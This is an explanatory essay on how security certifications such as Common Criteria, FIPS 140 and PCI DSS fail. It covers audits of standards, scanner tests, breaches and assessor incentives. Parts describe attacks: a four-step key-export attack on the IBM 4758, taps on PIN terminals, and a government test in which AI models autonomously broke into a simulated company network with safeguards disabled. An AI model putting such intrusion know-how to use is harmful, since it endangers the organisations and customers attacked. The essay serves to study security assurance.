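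His own evidence weakens this defence. Many buyers specified A1 for systems whose users were all cleared for almost all the data, though B1 would have been enough. One demanded A2, a class that had been dropped because nobody could yet build such a system. A procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2 because only Multics had that rating, so the requirement would have excluded all competition. Even the centre's director and most of its office chiefs resisted using the products on its list of evaluated systems. A simple ranking was easy to put in a contract, but it did not help buyers work out which properties they needed.

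Both men took part in the events and have their own work to defend. Lipner had cancelled an A1 product for lack of customers and later led the team behind Microsoft's process for developing secure software, while Schaefer had helped to write the criteria. They disagree mostly about whether better wording and faster evaluations would have rescued mandatory access control. Faster evaluations might well have lowered prices, but they would not have made it easier for colleagues to share files or given banks a reason to classify their data.

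### What perfect compliance leaves open

Later lists covered more ordinary risks, such as malware, stolen passwords and unpatched software. In 2020, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined three of these lists in *Compliance Cautions*: the US tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, PCI DSS for payment cards, and one of the security standards for the North American electricity grid. They assumed an organisation complied perfectly with the text and did nothing more, then looked for anything that could still leave it insecure.

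Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, first read the tax rules line by line. Each recorded problems independently, and the team kept only those that everyone agreed on. Smaller groups then audited the other two standards the same way. Agreement among the researchers, adjusted for chance, was about 0.8 in all three audits, which is usually considered high. The team found 148 security concerns and asked four compliance specialists to review 49 of them.

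| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Reviewed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

One concern was that the tax rules describe how to restore a system after an attack but do not require technicians to check the backup first. An organisation could follow the procedure exactly and reinstall a copy that the attacker had already infected. Another was that the grid standard requires operators to keep only 90 days of event logs. Some intruders stay in a network for years before anyone notices them, so a compliant operator may have deleted the records of how they got in before an investigation begins. The specialist who reviewed the grid standard confirmed this problem, explaining that many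 devices on the grid can store only limited logs and that operators are reluctant to connect extra equipment that could be attacked or lead to a fine.

The tax rules also required users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. An organisation might have made a better decision here without the list. The requirement was in a part of the rules copied from an old edition of the NIST catalogue, which NIST had since updated twice. That part accounted for 40 of the 81 concerns about tax data. If Herley is right that lists grow because nobody can prove an item unnecessary, we should expect outdated requirements like this one. Copying makes them harder to remove, because a correction to the original does not change the copies.

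Only 45 of the 148 concerns were what the researchers called data vulnerabilities, where following the text would create the conditions for a breach. Another 100 came from missing detail or ambiguous wording, and three were controls that nobody could enforce. The tax rules, for instance, required a review of access policies after any "significant change" without defining the term or naming a reviewer. An organisation could declare every change insignificant, or assign the review to a recruiter with no security training. The standards mostly covered relevant properties, but often without requirements that an assessor could check.

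The specialists approved 46 of the 49 concerns they reviewed, but the same proportion may not hold for the other 99, because the researchers deliberately chose the more serious concerns for review. *How to Hack Compliance*, a companion paper on the study's methods, explains that the researchers approached about 20 specialists through personal contacts. Only one specialist reviewed the card standard, and only one reviewed the grid standard. "Confirmed" meant that a specialist had seen the problem or its consequences in practice, while "plausible" meant only that it could occur somewhere. Most of the grid concerns were rated plausible.

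The assumption of perfect but minimal compliance may also make the standards look worse than they are in practice. The two specialists from New York City's cyber security agency rejected a concern about the names of taxpayers' relatives because the agency encrypted entire tax records anyway. The grid specialist said that other standards in the same series covered some of the gaps. But all four specialists had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, so an organisation that aimed only to pass would have little reason to do more.

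Stevens and colleagues did not count the attacks the standards prevented, or compare organisations that used them with others that did not. Their results show that an organisation can comply with a standard and still be insecure, which few people who write standards would deny. A list that left 148 problems unsolved could still have prevented thousands of others. The study raises more concern about how lists get corrected. The researchers contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. Organisations that maintain public databases of software flaws refused to record the problems because they were not in software. The card industry was more responsive, and version 4 of PCI DSS included one of the changes the researchers had recommended.

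### Standards as arguments

Stevens and colleagues relied on experience to spot what could go wrong. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) proposed a more systematic way to judge whether conforming to a standard is sufficient, by rewriting the standard as an argument and looking for gaps in its logic.

An analyst begins with the claim that people want a certificate to support, such as "this product adequately protects its users' data". The analyst takes the evidence from the standard's requirements and the intermediate steps from its stated objectives, then draws the argument as a diagram without clarifying confusing language or filling in missing steps. The analyst then looks for hidden assumptions, vague terms and fallacies, and for useful evidence that the standard does not require. Finally, the analyst rereads the text to check that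 each problem is in the standard and not just in the diagram.

Graydon tried the method on Common Criteria. He found 173 apparent problems and discarded 52 of them at the final check. Of the 121 that remained, 60 involved missing or inadequate evidence, 28 involved misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 involved vague wording.

Common Criteria's requirements left some gaps. Evaluators' findings about source code apply to a product only if the vendor built the product from that code. At the higher assurance levels, Common Criteria required source code from which a vendor could build the product without further design decisions, but it did not require complete evidence that the vendor had done so. It also required development tools to be "well-defined", which ensures that an engineer can tell what an instruction means but not that the tool carries it out correctly.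 Finally, it required analysis showing that all of a product's security interfaces had been "tested", but the guide for evaluators accepted this if each interface was matched to a test, however superficial.

Common Criteria had already been through several rounds of expert review, so the number of remaining problems suggests that ordinary review misses a lot. But a single analyst without particular expertise in security did the work, and no outside specialists checked his findings. He also left out the evaluators' guide when he drew the argument, although it clarifies some of the standard's terms. An experienced evaluator might fill many of the gaps without being told to. As with the audit of the three US standards, a logical gap is a reason for less confidence in a certificate, but it does not show that any certified product was insecure.

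The method also tends to make lists longer. Graydon and Kelly hold that a standard should require every useful form of evidence unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the confidence gained, so most of their suggested improvements add tests, reviews or documents. By contrast, according to Lipner, the countries that run Common Criteria later concluded that examining detailed design documents brought no benefit, and turned to narrowly specified security features with set tests for each. These requirements are much easier to check, but passing them supports a smaller claim about the product.

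## Whether a certificate describes the system in use

The Orange Book specified what a product in each class had to do. Common Criteria, which grew out of the Orange Book and similar European and Canadian standards in the 1990s, lets the vendor decide most of this, so two certified operating systems may have met quite different requirements. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer has to find out which version, features and conditions of use it covers.

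### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first defines the target of evaluation, the product or part of a product that a laboratory will examine. It then writes a security target, a document that sets out the boundaries of the evaluation, the assumed conditions of use, the security functions the vendor claims, and how thoroughly the laboratory should check them.

Functional requirements cover what the product does, such as recording failed logins. Assurance requirements cover the evidence for those claims, such as design documents, tests and searches for weaknesses. A vendor can take both from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. But Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, pointed out that profiles were optional and that independent groups had to do a lot of work to write them. According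 to the trade magazine GCN, a laboratory could evaluate a product without a profile by using the vendor's own statement of what the product was meant to do.

Assurance requirements come in seven packages called evaluation assurance levels (EAL1 to EAL7). According to a guide for evaluators from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the evaluator reads only the specifications of the product's external interfaces at EAL1. EAL2 adds the internal design, and EAL4 adds the source code. A higher level doesn't add anything to the vendor's claims. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that a program that very reliably paints the screen red could still earn an EAL4 rating, even if the customer needs software that paints it black.

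Two rules in IPA's guide limit what counts as a vulnerability. A weakness matters only if it compromises a function in the security target, so an evaluator may disregard a fault that lets an attacker crash the product. The evaluator also disregards any weakness that attackers could not exploit under the assumed conditions of use. These rules are reasonable, because no product is secure in every setting and a laboratory cannot test everything, but they allow a vendor to improve its chances of certification by claiming fewer functions or assuming less hostile conditions. A government certification body is supposed to check that the security target is appropriate before it issues a certificate.

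### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* examines the requirements behind the certificate, which Microsoft took from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, with some additions. The profile was for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" needing protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people, and did not fully cover malicious developers or administrators.

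Shapiro read this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, use email, or install software from anyone the owner did not completely trust. He thought even a word processor was probably ruled out, because Microsoft had accidentally shipped CDs containing viruses several times. An office could therefore run the version the laboratory had examined and still break the certificate's conditions when someone opened an email.

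Jim Hughes, a participant in an online discussion, objected that the profile also described its environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called that word "very unfortunate" and blamed "grade inflation" among people who worried that assurance would seem impossibly difficult. That explanation is speculation about motives, but the profile explicitly excludes determined attackers.

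Some of his other criticisms went too far. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation did not have to examine the software at all, but under IPA's guide, which covers a later version of Common Criteria, evaluators read source code at that level. He was also developing a competing research operating system, which he expected to reach EAL7. But he acknowledged that commercial Unix-based systems such as Linux did no better, and that the profile was the most complete then available for operating systems, so Microsoft may have had no stronger standard profile to choose.

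Settings can create a similar gap. In GCN's *Red Hat, Sun aim for security certification* (2005), Shapiro described spending days on a shipped product, turning off features that break the security of the base system. Kurth, another expert, explained that if many services were left open, guaranteeing that nobody could misuse any of them would take an extreme amount of work. Evaluating a stripped-down configuration takes much less work, but a customer who leaves the extra services on is using a configuration that nobody evaluated.

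### A certified part in an uncertified system

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) notes that the Ware Report proposed two kinds of certification in 1970. Design certification would establish that a system's safeguards work as intended, and installation certification would check the equipment on site, its communication links and the procedures of the organisation running it. The report also called for periodic recertification. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 provide only design certification.

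Design certification can miss part of a system, as it did with the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys. The device had the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4, and its physical defenses included layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation did not include the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys.

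That software was supposed to prevent any one person from learning the most sensitive keys, which were 112 bits long. It allowed users to export such a key only if they encrypted it under another 112-bit key, because an attacker could find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility. Murdoch and colleagues describe how an attacker could get around this:

1. Have the device generate two 56-bit keys, and find their values by trying every possibility. In 2001 this took two days.
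2. Join the two keys to make a 112-bit key. The software allowed this because it did not bind the two halves of a long key together.
3. Have the device export its other keys encrypted under the new key, which it treated as strong.
4. Decrypt them, since the attacker knows both halves.

The attacker did not need to touch the mesh. The hardware's certificate was accurate, but the safety of the banks' keys also depended on software that the certificate did not cover.

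### The PIN terminals

UK shops use terminals where customers insert a bank card and type a PIN. For *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for less than $20 each. Visa had approved both. Visa required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or inserting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or be detected.

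The researchers defeated the Ingenico by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole in a rear compartment until it touched the line that carried data between the card and the terminal. For the Dione, they drilled a hole 0.8 mm wide and inserted a needle. With practice, either attack took minutes. The line carried the PIN and card details unencrypted, which was enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash. For a BBC programme in February 2008, the researchers tapped a terminal from a London shop and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the terminal's sensors.

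Both terminals failed requirements that they had officially met, so assessors were partly to blame, but other parts of the payment system also contributed. The terminals protected their own encryption keys fairly well. The PIN was unencrypted because British banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt it, which saved perhaps a dollar per card on 70 million accounts. The copied card was useful because banks still accepted magnetic strips. An industry insider told the researchers that individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but that designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the whole. The core specifications for chip cards were 726 pages long, and no single document explained the overall security design.

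Drimer and colleagues doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirements. They proposed a thin circuit board, not yet built, that would sit inside the card slot and read the same data. If the board worked, a more careful laboratory could have refused to approve the terminals, but protecting customers would have required encryption or a change in what banks accepted.

The Ingenico terminal had also passed what APACS, the UK banks' trade association, called a "Common Criteria" evaluation. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the British scheme, told the researchers that the terminal had been evaluated but never certified. A licensed laboratory had written a secret report for APACS, and no government body had checked the work. GCHQ objected only to false claims that a product was "Common Criteria certified", so anyone could call a product "Common Criteria evaluated".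 The official list of certified products was headed "List of evaluated products", and it included no PIN terminals.

GCHQ's distinction is correct, so the Ingenico case is not an example of a failed Common Criteria certificate. However, a shopkeeper could hardly have known the difference, and according to Murdoch and colleagues, some vendors described such terminals as certified anyway. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and that very few British terminals had been compromised. Murdoch and colleagues say that criminals were attacking the i3300 in similar ways before the research appeared.

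### Patches and obsolete products

Even a certificate that covers the right features in the right setting goes out of date. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, explains that a certificate covers specific software and hardware versions and that differences from them "will break the certification". The Windows 2000 certificate covered the system with its third service pack and one further patch. A customer who installed the next security patch no longer had the certified version but was probably safer, because the certified version still had the flaw, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs.

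Slow evaluations widen the gap. According to GovLoop, a website for government employees, an EAL4 certificate takes 12 to 18 months. Some computer motherboards are sold for less time than that, so a new certificate may describe hardware that is no longer for sale. Vendors told GCN in 2007 that buyers often had to choose between an evaluated product that was obsolete or needed an update and a current but unevaluated one.

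Audrey Dale, who directed the US scheme, acknowledged that this was "a huge problem". The scheme let laboratories evaluate only what had changed in later releases. Symantec, a security software company, wanted evaluations to begin during development, but Dale insisted on a finished product. Starting earlier would have produced certificates sooner, but the design might have changed before the product reached customers. Evaluating only the changes avoids that problem, provided the evaluator can tell which older parts a change affects.

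A certificate can also go out of date even if the product stays the same, because attackers improve. Murdoch and colleagues recommend recertifying payment terminals when criminals become more capable, as well as at fixed intervals. Terminal certificates did expire, but usually after the manufacturer had discontinued the model.

### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Under Common Criteria, a product with vulnerabilities can pass if evaluators estimate that the difficulty of exploiting each one is above a set level. They score five factors and add up the points. The values below are from IPA's guide.

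| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | Under a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4 |
| Technical expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7 |
| Access to the product without being noticed | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; made to order 7 |

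A product at EAL1 to EAL3 must resist attacks that score up to 9 points, and one at EAL4 must resist attacks that score up to 13. If the easiest way to exploit a flaw scores above the limit, the laboratory can pass the product with the flaw still in it.

In one of IPA's examples, an expert takes up to two weeks to break into a product by modifying an attack tool from the internet. The attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for the modified tool, for a total of 12. The product therefore passes at EAL1 to EAL3 and fails at EAL4.

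Now suppose a cheap AI model gives a layman the same skill. The points for expertise drop from 6 to 0, which lowers the total to 6. The same product, with the same flaw, now fails at every level from EAL1 up. The table also shows the case where the attacker still needs to be proficient and the case where the customer's defences make unnoticed access moderately difficult.

| | Expert, no AI | Proficient, with AI | Layman, with AI | Layman, with AI, harder access |
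|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| EAL1 to EAL3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| EAL4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

AI can change the result by replacing only part of the expertise. An evaluator might count the model as equipment instead, but a model that anyone can use would presumably be standard equipment, which adds no points. The model might also save time or modify the tool, which would lower the total further.

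IPA warns evaluators that scores fall as hardware improves and new attack tools appear, and tells them to use current information instead of relying on past evaluations. This keeps new certificates realistic but does not change those already issued on the basis of earlier scores.

### How cheap expertise has become

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published evidence that AI can supply this kind of expertise. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether models could break in without human help. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers analysed likely threats and had its security design reviewed, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the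 work took five months and involved a specialist security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. As recently as April, AI Security Institute researchers reported the first model to complete an attack on a much easier network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

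On the Common Criteria scale, a median of 15.4 hours would score zero for time, and a model that builds its own tools might reduce the score for equipment. But the AI Security Institute tested attacks on a network, not on a certified product, and did not score them on this scale. It also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping attackers, so it cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do.

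The test was also easier than a real break-in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access. The results are therefore much better evidence that expertise has become easy to obtain than that access has. In the worked example, adding 4 points for harder access was enough for the product to pass again at EAL1 to EAL3. Whether an old certificate still holds may therefore depend on how well the customer monitors its network, which the laboratory never examined.

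### Narrower profiles with set tests

The shift Lipner described, towards narrow requirements with set tests, has also reduced the role of assurance levels. The countries that run Common Criteria recognise each other's certificates under an international arrangement, but the current version covers them only up to EAL2, according to a Red Hat announcement carried by TMCnet (2020). Red Hat's operating systems had previously held certificates at EAL4 with additions. A buyer who compared only the numbers might think the newer products were less secure, although the requirements behind the numbers had changed.

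Red Hat's *Common Criteria Customer FAQ* says that in 2026 the US and many of its partners use protection profiles almost exclusively, because the results are easier to measure and repeat. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, and BSI, Germany's federal cyber security office, worked together on the *General-Purpose Operating System Protection Profile*. A separate 84-page part of the profile covers the documents and activities an evaluation requires.

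NIAP has also limited how much a vendor can leave out of an evaluation. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* describes a rule, updated in February 2025, that a profile must include a product's core functionality, meaning "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". This should prevent a company from selling a product as a firewall, for example, while certifying only its login screen. The rule offers less protection for secondary features, which attackers can also exploit. If an evaluator finds a flaw in one of them, the vendor might still be able to withdraw the feature from the evaluation, as the rules that GAO audited allowed.

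Profiles with set tests clarify what a certificate covers, but they do not stop customers from changing settings or connecting a certified product to an insecure one. Profiles also have to be updated as attacks change. The revision history in NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) lists a major revision in August 2015 and a version in May 2018 that incorporated rulings on technical questions. The next version, in 2019, changed only the formatting. NIAP added two-factor authentication to the profile in September 2022.

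## Whether assessors find the faults

A certificate can cover the right version of a product, in the right setting, and still be wrong because the assessor overlooked a fault. Buyers rarely learn how often this happens, since they see only the certificate. The most direct evidence comes from three researchers who planted faults in a website and then bought certificates for it under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard.

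The card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. Shops show their banks that they comply by answering a questionnaire about their own security and having a scanning company probe their website from outside every quarter. The largest shops must also have an auditor visit. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) reports that the thresholds vary, but businesses with fewer than a million card transactions a year generally don't need an audit. Most online shops therefore qualify with only a scan and a questionnaire.

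The fullest version of the questionnaire has 340 questions, and the researchers judged that a scanner could check only 31 of the answers. If no auditor visits, the accuracy of the rest depends on the shop's honesty and competence. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for lying, although a card company may fine a shop after a breach.

### A shop with 35 planted faults

Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop from software that real merchants use, and planted 35 faults in it. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes, and no outside scan could detect them. Scanners could in principle detect the other 29, and the council's rules require a shop to repair 26 of those before it can pass.

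The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which had the council's approval, at list prices from roughly $250 to $2,995 a year. Two offered free trials with the same features as the paid service. After each scan, the researchers repaired only what the company required and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. They could then distinguish faults the company missed from faults it reported but did not require the shop to fix.

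| Scanner | Approved | List price | Faults detected (of 29) | Faults left at certification | Reported but left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six companies certified a shop that still sent login details without encryption. Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's technology, so a customer could pay $495 or $2,995 for the same result. The $250 service left fewer faults than either.

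None of the six found the planted SQL injection faults, which let an attacker run commands on a site's database by typing them into a form. They also missed a cross-site scripting fault, which lets an attacker plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers. The detailed results show that Scanner 2 detected cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, although the paper's introduction says that no approved company did. The abstract also says that all six companies broke the council's scanning rules, while the main text says that five did.

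The scanners did test for the difficult faults. The shop's logs recorded between 24,000 and 147,000 requests per scan, many of them attempts to find SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The researchers then ran four general-purpose website scanners on the faults that the PCI scanners had missed. Only one, a free tool called ZAP, found either of the two SQL injection faults. Such faults are hard to find from outside, so a more conscientious company with the same technology might have missed them too.

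That does not excuse every failure. Another free tool, w3af, reported the unencrypted logins. All six PCI scanners detected that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, but only two companies required a repair. Scanner 2 also required a repair for an SQL injection fault that did not exist, because its test wrongly treated the way the shop switched between currencies as a sign of one.

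Six companies are a small sample of the 97 the council had approved, but the researchers had looked for ones that seemed to be of high quality, so they probably did not pick the worst. They did not test on-site audits, which would have required an auditor's cooperation, so their results show little about how well a human auditor examines a large retailer.

### Faults in real shops

To check whether real shops had similar faults, Rahaman and colleagues wrote a tool that ran 17 of the 29 tests, leaving out any that might disrupt a live site. They used it on 1,203 websites that took card payments, and 1,031 (86%) had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. For example, 14% sent sensitive information without encryption and 5% left a database open to the internet.

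The most common disqualifying fault, found at 63% of sites, was loading a script from another company's server without checking whether anyone had altered it. An attacker who broke into the other company could use the script to steal card details from the shop. The researchers rated this fault as medium in severity because the attacker would first have to write a malicious script. If this fault did not disqualify a shop, the failure rate would be lower than 86%, but still at least 43%, because that share of sites had two or more disqualifying faults.

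The researchers assumed that these shops had passed their scans, because banks require it. Some shops might never have submitted a report, and their banks might not have noticed. The 86% therefore measures how well the whole scheme worked, including enforcement by the banks.

### The breach at Target

Target, one of the largest US retailers, did undergo a full assessment. The security company Trustwave certified it on 20 September 2013, according to Mulligan's *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (2014). Mulligan, then Target's chief financial officer, told a Senate committee in the same document that the company had met about 300 requirements. Intruders entered its network on 12 November, 53 days after the certification. They stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal information of up to 70 million people. Target later reported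 costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and experts' analyses. The intruders apparently sent infected emails to a refrigeration contractor and stole its login for Target's billing system. From there they reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card data from memory before the registers encrypted it. Target's security software reportedly raised an alarm each time the intruders installed the program that sent the data out, but the security staff did not act. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

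Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon, which investigates breaches and assesses companies against PCI DSS, to test its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site that obtained the confidential results, reports that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. A retailer that large is unlikely to have rebuilt its network in the few weeks after Trustwave certified it, so the weakness was probably already there.

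It is less clear whether Trustwave should have failed Target for this. Target said in its annual report that the assessor had approved the part of the network that handled card data, and the contractor's login was for a system outside that part. The committee's staff noted that PCI DSS required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, but that the billing system was not technically one of them. They also repeated a theory that the intruders had used a default account in management software. The standard required companies to remove or change such accounts. If that theory is correct, the account is the best candidate for a fault the assessor should have caught. But no inspection in September could have caught staff ignoring alarms in November. Target's breach is therefore weaker evidence against its assessor than the dates suggest.

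### Whether a compliant company has ever been breached

Target joined a growing list of companies that had passed an annual PCI inspection and then reported a breach within a year, according to the payments trade magazine Digital Transactions (2014). The card industry replies that these companies were no longer compliant when the intruders broke in. Ellen Richey, a senior executive at Visa, told senators that Visa had yet to see card data stolen from a company that was fully compliant at the time (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-531*).

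Richey had said much the same in 2009, Computerworld reported, after intruders broke into Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor. Visa had just removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies. It still let both handle Visa payments, according to Digital Transactions, and Heartland regained its compliant status on 30 April.

A single compliant victim would refute Visa's claim, but to count as fully compliant, a company has to meet hundreds of requirements at all times on every system that handles card data. Someone investigating a breach already knows how the attackers got in and can look for a lapse at that point. There will usually be one, because most attacks exploit something like a weak password or a missed update.

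The investigator may also have a client with money at stake. The Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* reports that Target told financial regulators it expected the card networks' investigator to claim Target had not been compliant. How much Target owed depended partly on whether courts agreed.

To judge the claim, we also need to know what share of companies are compliant when nothing has gone wrong. Verizon (2015) found that only 29% were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. If 29% of companies were compliant at any given time and compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, there would be about a 3% chance that ten breached companies were all non-compliant (0.71¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Ten such cases in a row would therefore be fairly good evidence that the standard helped.

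Verizon (2017) reported a higher rate of compliance, 55.4%, among companies at their interim reviews, and said that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. At that rate, ten non-compliant victims in a row would be about a hundred times less likely by chance. But the calculation works only if investigators judge victims by the same criteria that assessors apply to everyone else. A fair test would give assessors records from before the breaches, for both victims and similar companies that were not breached, without revealing which were which.

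Verizon had earlier found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than its PCI customers. This claim is easier to test, because it allows for some compliant victims and further data could show that it is wrong. However, Verizon's customers had chosen to pay for assessments and may already have been more careful than the victims.

Another Verizon figure casts doubt on the word "never". Of the breached companies in its 2011 investigations that were subject to PCI DSS, 96% did not comply with it, according to the legal news service Out-Law (2012). That implies that about 4% did comply, though they may have lost something other than card data. Many of the non-compliant companies were small businesses, some of which had not even completed their self-assessments, so no assessor had vouched for them.

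Even if Visa's claim is true, it gives little reason to trust certificates. If Target was non-compliant on 12 November, either Trustwave had made a mistake or a certificate from an annual inspection had gone out of date in less than eight weeks. Either way, a bank that relied on the certificate would have been misled.

### Who pays the assessor

Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning company might make more money than a strict one, because shops that keep failing may switch to another company. This problem affects any scheme in which a company chooses and pays its own assessor.

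Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, analyse it using the economics of markets in which sellers know more than buyers. They begin with George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale, half reliable and worth $2,000, and half "lemons" worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. At that price the owners of reliable cars won't sell, and soon almost every car on the market is a lemon and the price is close to $1,000. A trustworthy certificate would solve the problem by letting the owners of reliable cars prove that they are reliable.

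A certificate helps buyers tell good sellers from bad ones only if it costs good sellers less to get. With a strict assessor it does, because a bad seller has to fix the car before it can pass. With a lenient assessor, both pay the same fee, and the bad seller may have more to gain from the certificate. The result is what economists call adverse selection, where the certificate attracts the sellers that buyers most need to avoid.

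Competition between assessors can make them more lenient. Anderson and Fuloria compare assessors to the private companies that sell school-leaving exams in England, where schools choose the exams they think are easiest. The designers of Common Criteria expected this, so they had national authorities license the laboratories. But Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later turned up in products it had evaluated.

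They give an example of why an authority might hesitate to challenge a laboratory. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany thought a French proposal for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, was insecure. The French wrote a protection profile to suit their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate the design. The British government had licensed the laboratory, and challenging its work would have undermined confidence in the whole evaluation system, so the government accepted the design.

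Losses often fall on someone who had no say in choosing the assessor. When criminals used a stolen card and PIN, British banks could cite the system's security certification as a reason to blame the customer. Anderson and Fuloria argue that this weakened the banks' motive to prevent fraud, and note that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the system arrived. Other changes, such as the spread of online shopping, could also have caused the rise, so the argument about incentives is more convincing than the statistic.

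### Trust seals on untrustworthy websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested for adverse selection in privacy seals, badges that websites display to reassure visitors. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Edelman identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave a different email address to each website, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to check for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on the company's advisory board.

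TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, had given its seal to 924 of roughly half a million popular websites. Of those 924, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal, so visitors should have trusted a site less if it had one. The difference persisted when Edelman adjusted for popularity and type of site, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that could disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

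In the invented example of the 1,000 firms, careful firms were more likely to apply for certificates, which made a useless scheme look effective. TRUSTe seems to have had the opposite problem, with less careful websites more likely to apply. Edelman's data don't show that the seal made any website worse, and the seal could even have improved sites that were still worse than average.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or pages first. This is compatible with Edelman's results, since a certifier can reject some bad applicants and still approve many others. Edelman also describes weak enforcement after certification, reporting that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

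However, TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site sent or ban spyware in its downloads, so an assessor could have applied them perfectly and still certified some of these sites. Edelman replies that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good practice. If they do, his main result partly reflects what the list left out. The complaints and the payment arrangements are better evidence about the assessor.

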